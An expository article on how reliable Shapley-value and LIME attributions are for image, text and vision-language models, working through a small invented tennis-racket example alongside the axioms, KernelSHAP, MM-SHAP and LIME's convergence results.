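# How reliable Shapley-value and local surrogate explanations are on images, text and combined inputs

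## What feature attribution is and what makes it reliable

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for how much it contributed to the output. For text, each word gets a number. For a photograph, the scores are usually shown as a heat map laid over the picture. Scores can be positive or negative. If a classifier labels a film review "negative", for example, the word "dull" may get a positive score because it moved the output towards that label, while "funny" gets a negative score because it moved the output away from it.

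Feature attribution is post-hoc, meaning that it is done after training and leaves the model unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind attribution scores, distinguishes attribution from interpretability, which it treats as a property of the model, namely how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. The survey also distinguishes attribution from causal analysis. If the word "smoker" in a patient's file gets a high score, the model probably relies on that word, but the score doesn't show whether smoking causes anything.

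The two best-known methods that work on any model are SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, and LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. SHAP comes from game theory and LIME from regression, but both remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods work this way and that three choices define each of them: how the method removes a part, which behaviour of the model it tracks (such as the probability of the predicted class), and how it condenses the resulting outputs into a score or a selection of parts. SHAP and LIME differ mainly in the third choice, so a problem with removal itself affects both.

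Comparisons also include other families of methods, which need access to the model's internals. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up these rates along a path from a reference input to the real one. Relevance propagation passes the output score back layer by layer to the inputs, keeping the total constant. Attention methods use the weights that determine how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, mixes information between parts of its input. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications on multimodal and related models and found that attention methods were the most common choice.

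### Who uses the scores

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They found that the most common users of attributions were machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug the models they built. Feature attribution was the most popular explanation technique, and its most common form was Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. Some attributions went to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Regulation obliges financial firms to review every deployed model internally, and their data scientists hoped that explanations would help to show in these audits that a model was sound.

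A newer survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a similar pattern among 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution had been used by 70.6% of them, across 16 techniques, and 52.9% named debugging as a goal, while 8.8% named regulatory compliance. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and the respondents may well have been keener on explanations than their colleagues. Practitioners do audit products, though. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that they often use responsible-AI toolkits for this and increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features their stakeholders care about.

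In medicine, attribution could help clinicians review a model's output. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) includes a test that uses LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works on any model) to score the words behind a model's emergency decisions in clinical triage. Researchers also use attribution scores to study models in general. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) applies Shapley values to four vision-language models, which take images and text together, to measure how much each model relies on images and how much on text.

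The harm a wrong score can do depends on who receives it. An engineer who suspects from a heat map that a model relies on a watermark can remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes, but a loan applicant who reads that income was the deciding factor has no similar way to check.

### Units, masks and the value function

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Scoring each number would take a lot of computation, and the result would be nearly unreadable because a single pixel means very little. Attribution methods therefore group the numbers into units and score each unit. Square patches of 16 by 16 pixels divide the image into 14 × 14 = 196 units. Superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, follow the outlines of objects better than square patches do. In text, the units are usually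 words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

Larger units are possible too. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes MM-SHAP, which scores image patches together with words, and PixelSHAP, which scores groups of pixels belonging to one concept. The paper's own method scores the frames of a video. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) treats the whole image as one unit and the whole text as another. The choice of unit affects what the scores can show, because a patch border may split an object's score and a single score for the whole image cannot show which object mattered.

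N is the set of units, and d is the number of units in it. A mask is a subset S of N containing the units to keep, or equivalently a list of d ones and zeros. Most models cannot accept an input with missing units, so a filler replaces the units outside S, such as grey pixels, a blur or a special token that marks a missing word. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the units in S are kept. For a vision-language model, *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) defines v(S) as the model's confidence in a given answer, with a heavily blurred or blank image and masked tokens as the filler.

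For a unit i outside S, v(S with i) − v(S) is the effect of adding i to the mask S. The Shapley value of i is the average of these effects over all orders in which the units can be added. LIME fits a linear function to v over a sample of masks.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because d units have 2^d possible masks. That is 8 masks for three units, about a million for twenty, and about 10^59 for the 196 patches of one ordinary image. Adding a ten-token question to the image multiplies the number by 1,024. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at around twenty features. Beyond that, a general-purpose method has to use a sample of the masks. Ten thousand masks already take a lot of computing for a large model, yet they are only one in 10^55 of the masks in the full calculation for the 196-patch image. High dimension also weakens the signal from each unit.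 Neighbouring patches tend to show much the same thing, so removing one may hardly change the output even when the region as a whole determines it.

### The tennis racket

Later sections illustrate the methods and tests with an example small enough to work out by hand. Its question, "Is there a tennis racket?", comes from Ky and colleagues, who pair it with a photograph. In their case, the model's confidence barely changed as they deleted the image region that a human annotator had marked as the racket. They blame redundancy, meaning that the model could get the answer from elsewhere.

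The small version has three units: the word "racket" (T), the image patch with the racket (R) and the court behind it (B). The other words of the question always stay in place. The outputs below are invented and show the gain in the model's score for "yes" over the input with all three units missing.

| Units kept | What remains of the input | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | neither the word nor the picture | 0 |
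| T | the word only | 0.2 |
| R | the racket patch only | 0 |
| B | the court only | 0 |
| R, B | the picture without the word | 0 |
| T, R | the word and the racket patch | 0.8 |
| T, B | the word and the court | 0.6 |
| T, R, B | everything | 0.9 |

The word alone gives a gain of 0.2, which could happen if most questions about rackets in the training data had the answer "yes". The picture alone gives no gain, because without the word the question is no longer about a racket. With the racket patch removed, the gain is still 0.6, because the court provides much of the same evidence as the racket.

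In the table, the racket patch (R) raises the output by 0.6 when added to the word alone, by 0.3 when added to the word and the court together, and by nothing when the word is absent. All three figures are correct. A method that reports a single number for R's contribution has to weight them, and the table does not determine the weights.

### Four questions inside "reliable"

People who call an attribution reliable may mean any of four things, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

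Estimation error is the gap between the computed score and the exact value that the method defines. The racket example has none, because eight model calls fill the whole table, but an explanation over 196 patches nearly always has some. Even an exact score can measure something other than what its reader has in mind. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients, computed exactly, gives each input half the credit if the reference point is (0, 0), and gives the second input all the credit if the reference point is (1, 0).

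Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed. LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in production, points out that a compliance officer who must explain why a bank refused a loan would struggle to defend a reason that depends on the seed to a regulator. But a method can easily be stable without ever running the model. For example, one that always gave the top score to the first word of a text would be perfectly stable.

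Most people want an explanation to be faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as accurately representing the reasoning process behind the prediction. For scores that come from removing inputs, a narrower definition is more practical, namely how well the explanation reflects what the output depends on. Even this is hard to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary between tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition with two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the input, and the interventions must be valid, which for masking means that the model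 was trained on masked inputs. An image classifier trained only on whole photographs would fail the second condition, whatever its scores. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a judge who sees a model's prediction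 that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it.

The racket example is a milder case. Suppose a heat map gives all of the picture's credit to the racket patch and none to the court. Most people would approve, because they would look at the racket themselves, and the map could be the same on every run. Anyone who relied on it would expect the "yes" to disappear on a photograph of an empty court, but according to the table, the model keeps two thirds of its gain there. Written explanations have the same weakness. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models answering questions about chest X-rays often produce reasoning that sounds right but does not reflect how they decided.

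In practice, people often judge explanations by plausibility instead of the other criteria. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit ground truth for an explanation. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents checked explanations against expert knowledge, 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers. The interviewees named faithfulness and simplicity as the main requirements for a useful explanation, and 73% of them had low satisfaction with current methods.

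Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. That seems right for testing a method. When debugging, however, engineers hope to find cases where the heat map conflicts with an expert's judgement. The conflict may come from a bad model or a bad explanation, and engineers need independent evidence of faithfulness to tell which.

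### Four views of the scores

Researchers who accept the same table of outputs still disagree about the value of scores computed from it. Defenders of Shapley values argue that using them is justified because they are the only scores that meet a few reasonable conditions on sharing credit. Defenders of local surrogates argue that a simple model explains a complex one if it closely reproduces the complex model's outputs on masked versions of the input. Others reply that one score per unit hides joint effects, such as that of the word and the racket, so an explanation must also score interactions. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) goes further, calling separate explanations of image and text fundamentally flawed for models that combine them. Critics of feature attribution as a whole argue that even carefully computed scores cannot support the conclusions people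 draw from them, such as what the model would do if a highly scored unit were different.

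## The case for Shapley values

A single score for the racket patch has to weight its different effects on the output. Defenders of Shapley values would rather agree first on what a fair division of credit requires, and then accept whatever numbers follow, than have anyone pick those weights. Lloyd Shapley did this in 1953 for games in which several players earn a joint payout. In feature attribution, the units are the players and the model's output is the payout.

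### The formula

Suppose the units join the input one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. The credit then depends on the order. If the word "racket" comes first and the racket patch second, the patch gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but if the patch comes first, it gets nothing. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, each counted equally. Three units have six orders:

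| Order of arrival | Word (T) | Racket patch (R) | Court (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| T, B, R | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| R, T, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| R, B, T | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, T, R | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, R, T | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Many orders lead to the same calculation, because the credit for a unit depends only on which units came before it. The usual formula therefore sums over masks instead of orders. The Shapley value of unit i is

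φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all masks S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of units that S keeps. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the units before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of d! orders in all. With three units, the proportion is 1/3 for the empty mask, 1/6 for each mask with one unit and 1/3 for the mask with both other units. For the word, this gives 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, as in the table.

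### Why the axioms leave only one answer

The case for this average rests on four axioms. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the whole gain, which is 0.9 here. Symmetry means that two units get the same score if they have the same effect on every mask they could join. The dummy axiom gives zero to a unit that never changes the output. Linearity means that if a model adds up the outputs of two smaller models, a unit's score for the large model is the sum of its scores for the small ones.

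The racket example shows how these conditions are enough to determine a number. Its table of outputs is the sum of four simpler tables. The first adds 0.2 whenever the mask keeps the word. The second adds 0.6 whenever the mask keeps both the word and the racket patch, and the third adds 0.4 whenever it keeps both the word and the court. The last subtracts 0.3 when it keeps all three units, because the patch and the court provide some of the same evidence.

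Take the table for the word and the racket patch. The court never matters there, so it gets zero by the dummy axiom. The word and the patch are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry, and by efficiency each score has to be 0.3. In the same way, the word and the court get 0.2 each from their joint table, and every unit gets −0.1 from the table for all three. By linearity, the final scores are the sums:

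- word: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6
- racket patch: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- court: 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1

Anyone who accepts the axioms has no choice left at any step. Every table of outputs splits up like this, whatever the number of units, so the result is general. (The joint pieces are also the starting point for methods that score interactions.)

Simpler rules break at least one axiom. The most obvious rule removes each unit from the complete input and records the drop in the model's output. It gives 0.9 to the word, 0.3 to the racket patch and 0.1 to the court. These scores add up to 1.3, but the total gain is 0.9.

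People find Shapley values persuasive because they can judge the axioms without looking at any heat map. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, describes this as the advantage of the approach, because a user needs to examine only the axioms and not the formula that follows from them. The axioms also offer some protection against judging an explanation by how plausible it looks, since the court gets its 0.1 even if viewers find that odd. Critics who doubt that the reader of an explanation needs a fair division of credit are disputing the axioms rather than the proof.

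### What SHAP added

Researchers were using Shapley values to explain models before SHAP. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, extended a method by Štrumbelj and colleagues. It connected that method to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and Shapley regression values, which require retraining the model on every subset of the features.

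In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on these connections by defining a class of additive explanations. These explanations approximate a model's output as a constant plus the scores of the units present. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only one member of the class has a set of desirable properties. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), they wanted to unify six methods, including LIME. If the claim holds, any additive method that doesn't produce Shapley values lacks at least one of the properties.

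Lundberg and Lee's properties differ slightly from the four axioms. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness gives a score of zero to any unit absent from the original input. Consistency requires that if a unit's effect is at least as large in a second model as in the first for every mask, its score in the second model is not lower. An engineer who retrains a model and checks whether it now relies more on some feature would naturally want this property. Consistency comes from a theorem Young proved in 1985, which shows that efficiency, symmetry and a similar condition uniquely determine the Shapley value.

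Lundberg and Lee left symmetry off their list because they thought consistency implied it, but van Batenburg shows that it doesn't. His counterexample removes the units in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. This rule has all three listed properties but can treat identical units differently. If two units each give an output of 1 alone and give 3 together, the one removed first gets 2 and the other gets 1. In the racket example, removing the racket patch first, then the court and then the word gives the patch 0.3 and the court 0.4, while starting with the court gives the patch 0.6 and the court 0.1.

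The mistake barely weakens the case for SHAP. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are unique once symmetry is added as a condition, and few people would defend scores that depend on how the patches are numbered. He also corrects the conditions and the formula for inputs with some units already absent, but this correction makes no difference when every unit is present, as with a complete photograph and question.

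### KernelSHAP: the formula as a regression

Since most images have too many masks for the formula, KernelSHAP uses the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted linear regression. It looks for the constant φ₀ and the scores φ_i that minimise

Σ_S w(|S|) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i in S} φ_i ]².

In words, it predicts the output for each mask by adding up the scores of the units kept, and it makes the weighted squared errors as small as possible. The weight for a mask that keeps l of the d units is

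w(l) = 1 / ( l (d − l) C(d, l) ),

where C(d, l) is the number of different masks that keep l units. van Batenburg's version has an extra factor of d − 1, which multiplies all the weights alike and so leaves the solution unchanged. For the empty mask and the complete input, the weight is infinite. The fit therefore has to be perfect at both ends, so φ₀ equals the output with nothing kept and the scores add up to the whole gain.

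The racket example is small enough to solve by hand. Of the eight masks, the two at the ends fix φ₀ = 0 and φ_T + φ_R + φ_B = 0.9. The other six all have the weight 1/6, since 1 × 2 × 3 and 2 × 1 × 3 are both 6. Take the mask that keeps the word and the racket patch. Its output is 0.8, and the prediction is φ_T + φ_R, which equals 0.9 − φ_B, so the squared error is (φ_B − 0.1)². Rewriting the other pairs in the same way leaves two errors for each unit:

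- word: (φ_T − 0.2)² and (φ_T − 0.9)²
- racket patch: φ_R² and (φ_R − 0.3)²
- court: φ_B² and (φ_B − 0.1)²

Taken alone, each pair of errors is smallest when the score is at the midpoint, which is 0.55 for the word, 0.15 for the patch and 0.05 for the court. These scores sum to 0.75, which is 0.15 short of the required 0.9. Raising each score by 0.05 makes up the difference while adding the least error, and gives final scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

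For any number of units, van Batenburg uses the requirement on the sum to eliminate one score and then solves the remaining equations. The weight depends only on how many units a mask keeps, so the equations treat all units alike and have a simple exact solution. The score of unit i is the sum, over every set S that contains i, of v(S) minus the output for S without i, multiplied by (|S| − 1)! (d − |S|)! / d!. This is the Shapley formula, so a regression over all masks has no estimation error. Other weights would give other scores. For example, equal weights on all eight masks give 0.625, 0.225 and 0.125, which add up to 0.975.

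The scores are exact, but the fitted line can still match the model poorly. In the racket example, the line predicts 0.6 for the word alone, while the model outputs 0.2.

A regression is practical because it also works on a sample of the masks, although it then only estimates the Shapley values. The masks that keep l of the d units have a combined weight of 1 / (l (d − l)) in the regression. For an image of 196 patches, the masks that keep a single patch therefore have about 49 times the combined weight of those that keep half the patches. Faster estimators exist for particular kinds of model, but KernelSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

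### MM-SHAP: how much comes from the image and how much from the text

Shapley values for image patches and for words are shares of the same total, so it makes sense to add them up by modality. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) did this in *MM-SHAP* to detect what they call unimodal collapse, where a model that takes both images and text uses only one of them in practice. For example, a model might answer every "How many...?" question with "two" because that was the most common answer in training.

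Earlier tests removed or swapped one modality and measured the loss of accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank object that this method can't measure a modality's importance when the model answers incorrectly. A model that uses the image but misinterprets it is wrong with or without it, so the image appears to have no importance. The test also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption fits an image. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog will also reject it when the picture is removed, so the image again appears unimportant. Earlier studies also disagreed. Gat and colleagues found that models relied more on text, while Frank and colleagues found that they relied more on images.

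MM-SHAP treats image patches and text tokens as one set of units and masks them together. It estimates a Shapley value for each unit, then adds up the absolute values separately for text and image. The text share is the text total divided by the sum of both totals. In the racket example, the text total is 0.6 and the image total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the text share is 67% and the image share is 33%.

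Parcalabescu and Frank replaced removed text tokens with the [MASK] token and set the pixels of removed image patches to zero. They zeroed the pixels before the model processed the image, so that no information about a removed patch could leak into its neighbours. Most samples had 16 patches, and text tokens and patches together averaged about 40 units for typical captions. The method runs the model on 2p + 1 random masks for p units, so for 40 units it uses 81 of the roughly one trillion possible masks.

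They tested LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF fine-tuned for different tasks. The test tasks were answering questions about images (from the VQA and GQA datasets) and judging whether a caption fits an image. For the second task they used MSCOCO photographs with their own or random captions, and VALSE, a benchmark whose wrong captions differ from the right ones in only a word or phrase. The text shares were as follows.

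| Model | MSCOCO, own caption | MSCOCO, random caption | VQA | VALSE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | not tested | 50.7% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 51.5% | 41.9% |
| ALBEF, four versions | 56.6–64.1% | 54.3–62.8% | 66.7% (one version) | 56.0–62.4% |

So the models did not all rely more on the same modality, which may explain part of the earlier disagreement. Parcalabescu and Frank agree with Frank and colleagues about LXMERT, the one model that both earlier studies had tested, because its text share on VALSE was 41.9%. But LXMERT was balanced on VQA and relied mostly on text when the caption was random, so it relied more on images only in some tasks.

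On VALSE, the correlation between MM-SHAP shares and accuracy was around 0.02 for most models and tasks. When the counting task became harder, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, while its text share only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as a sign that MM-SHAP measures something that accuracy doesn't. The results are consistent with that, but a score that was always 50% would have no correlation with accuracy either.

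### Models that write their answers

LXMERT (2019), CLIP and ALBEF (both 2021) output a matching score or pick an answer, whereas newer vision-language models generate text one token at a time. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, the same two researchers extended MM-SHAP to these newer models. Each input unit gets a separate Shapley value for every token of the answer. Because some output tokens have much higher probabilities than others, the method divides the values for each output token by the sum of their absolute values, averages the results over the answer, and computes the shares as before. It again uses 2p + 1 masks for p input units. Prompts made the text longer, so most images had 36 patches. With about as many text tokens, this comes to roughly 145 masks.

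They tested four models with seven billion parameters each, on 100 random samples per dataset. They also had the models explain their answers, and measured the text share of the explanations. On VQA, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers | Text share of answer | Text share of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% |
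| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% |

The text share of answers was also between 84% and 96% on GQA and MSCOCO. The newest of the four models came out in August 2024, so these results are little evidence about the models of 2026. They suggest that all four models used the image more when explaining an answer than when giving it. The size of the difference is less certain, because explanations are longer than answers and the method averages each input unit's contributions over the output tokens before taking absolute values. If a unit makes one output token more likely and the next less likely, its contributions partly cancel. The paper describes averaging as a fair choice but does not claim that it is the best one.

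A model with an 85% text share may still rely on the picture. mPLUG-Owl3 answered 86% of the VQA questions correctly, while LXMERT answered only 31% correctly when Parcalabescu and Frank deleted the image. These are different models, but it seems unlikely that mPLUG-Owl3 did so well while making little use of the image. The racket example shows how a high text share can coincide with use of the picture. The text has a share of 67%, but without the picture it produces only 0.2 of the 0.9. The word gets much of its credit for making the picture relevant. Comparing the text shares of newer and older models is also risky, because the newer models' text included the prompt.

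### Do absolute values and few patches distort the shares?

MM-SHAP's shares depend on taking absolute values and cutting the image into few patches, two choices that the axioms don't cover. Suppose finer patches split the court's score of 0.1 into 0.3 for one half and −0.2 for the other, while everything else, including the model and the photograph, stays the same. The image still contributes 0.3 in total, but its absolute values now add up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, which raises the image share from 33% to 54%.

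Parcalabescu and Frank take absolute values because they want to know whether a unit is active, whichever way it pushes the output. This is a good reason, since with signed sums an image with one patch at 0.3 and another at −0.3 would seem to play no part, although both patches affect the output. They also want the image and the text to have similar numbers of units, so longer texts get more and smaller patches. That removes one obvious bias, since a ten-word caption would otherwise be compared with hundreds of patches. But the image share still depends on patch size, so a longer caption can change it simply by changing how the image is cut up.

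Absolute values also make estimation error harder to ignore. Errors in signed scores average out over a dataset, so Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the number of masks matters little for dataset averages. Errors in absolute values can instead accumulate. If a unit's true score is zero, estimates of 0.02 and −0.02 each add 0.02 to the total for its modality. With equal numbers of text and image units and errors of similar size, this pulls the text share towards 50%, so a balanced result like CLIP's is harder to interpret than a lopsided one. Averaging the shares over a dataset still gives a usable summary, but the axioms don't justify it. Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that linearity does, although it applies to the signed scores and not to ratios of absolute values.

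The shares are safest for comparing models on the same inputs with the same patches, and even then the signed scores are worth reporting too. Benova, Gregor and Gatt (2024) reported both in *CV-Probes*, where they used MM-SHAP to study whether models rely on verbs. One of their examples pairs the caption "A woman begs for money in the street" with a picture of a woman who is only sitting with a cup. On 50 samples, the text share was 73–89% for the model BLIP and 45–53% for FLAVA. The verb's average score was 0.30 when BLIP wrongly accepted a caption like the begging one, and −0.03 when it correctly rejected one. Their table shows that the verb made up 36% of the text's share in the correct rejections, although they concluded that it had no influence on those decisions. Most likely the verb mattered a good deal, but in different directions for different captions, so its signed scores averaged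 out to almost zero.

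## The case for local surrogate models

Defenders of local surrogate models think a score explains a prediction only if it helps to predict the model's output when parts of the input are removed. They therefore fit a simple model to the complex model's outputs on masked inputs, measure how well it fits, and use its coefficients as scores. They would reject a line that predicts three times the model's actual output for the word "racket" alone, which defenders of Shapley values can accept because their axioms concern how to share credit.

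### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

Here f is the complex model, x is the input, and π_x gives more weight to masked versions closer to x. L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs under these weights, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear g with at most K non-zero coefficients.

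In practice this takes six steps. The default settings below come from two mathematical studies of the software, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020).

1. Choose the units. In a text, they are the distinct words, so removing "good" deletes every "good". In an image, they are superpixels, which an algorithm called quickshift forms.
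2. Sample masks. The image version tosses a coin for each superpixel. The text version first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words at random.
3. Query the model on each masked input. Removed words simply disappear, while each removed superpixel takes on its own average colour.
4. Weight each mask by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D is 1 minus the square root of the proportion of units kept. The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default, which gives a weight of 0.98 to a mask that keeps 90% of the units, 0.50 to one that keeps half and 0.02 to one that keeps a tenth.
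5. Fit a sparse linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues pick K units with the Lasso, a regression that sets the coefficients of less useful units to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K units by weighted least squares.
6. Read off the coefficients. For a text, the user sees a short list of words with their coefficients. For an image, the user usually sees the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

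### Why its defenders prefer it

LIME needs only the model's outputs, and its running time depends on the number of masks and the speed of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 masks. Explaining a prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, argues for short explanations because nobody can follow one in which hundreds of features contribute, even if every weight is right. In one of its examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism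 group. Even someone who knows no machine learning can see from such a list that the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was an easy case for LIME, since the classifier relied on one visible region that superpixels could isolate.

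LIME can't express everything a model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing superpixels can't explain this label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Superpixels can also divide an image badly. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that they fail on noisy images, partly hidden objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and proposes that users draw their own. The model may also be too non-linear for any linear surrogate, even near the input. For this case, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate matches the model on the sampled masks and showing the result to the user.

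### Fitting a line to the racket example

The usual measure of fit is R². It equals 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's total squared error to that of always predicting the average output. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0.

Weighting all eight masks equally in the racket example gave coefficients of 0.625, 0.225 and 0.125. Each coefficient is the average output with the unit present minus the average output without it. For the racket patch, this is 0.425 − 0.2 = 0.225. The intercept, which is the prediction for the empty mask, is −0.175.

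| Units kept | Model's output | Fitted line | Shapley values added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.175 | 0 |
| T | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| R | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| R, B | 0 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| T, R | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.8 |
| T, B | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.7 |
| T, R, B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The squared errors of the fitted line add up to 0.155, and its R² is 0.85. Using the Shapley values as coefficients, with an intercept of 0, doubles that sum to 0.31 and lowers R² to 0.71. No other line can have a higher R² than the fitted one on these masks, because least squares minimises the sum of squared errors.

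However, the fitted coefficients don't add up to 0.9, and the line predicts only 0.8 for the complete input, which is the prediction that needed explaining. The Shapley values are exact for that input because they divide the whole gain of 0.9 among the units. The fitted line instead predicts the output for any mask as accurately as a line can. An auditor who has to account for the whole of a score needs values that add up to it, but the line is more useful to an engineer who wants to guess how the model would respond to a cropped picture.

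The two rules still have a lot in common. With equal weights on all masks, the fitted coefficients satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and fail only efficiency. Both rules are also inaccurate on the same mask, the one with the word alone, where the line predicts 0.45 and the model outputs 0.2. An R² of 0.85 is an average over masks, so it doesn't show which predictions are far off.

### What LIME converges to

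LIME's coefficients vary between runs, but Garreau and Mardaoui proved that with enough masks they settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the input and the settings. The theorem is little help in choosing the number of masks, because its bound grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the exponential term alone is about 6 × 10^27. Still, in their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the coefficients from the default 1,000 masks were close to the predicted values.

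If the kernel is very wide, so that all sampled masks count equally, the limit for images is the difference of averages that gave 0.625, 0.225 and 0.125 above. To check whether this is sensible, Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the limit for models simple enough to have an obvious right answer. One is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1 and all others get 0. If it spans p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), or a half for two superpixels and an eighth for four.

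Garreau and Mardaoui find this reasonable, since the relevant superpixels share the importance evenly. But the total shrinks, so four superpixels get 1/8 each, or 1/2 altogether, while their Shapley values would be 1/4 each and add up to 1. The coefficients are small because a linear model fits an all-or-nothing detector poorly. With equal weights on all masks, R² is p/(2^p − 1) for p superpixels, or 0.67 for two and 0.27 for four. Someone who saw only the heat map might take four faint patches for weak evidence, although removing any of them switches the output off. They could tell from the low R² that the fit is poor. The coefficient also depends on how the image is segmented, and it halves if even a sliver of the shape falls into a second superpixel.

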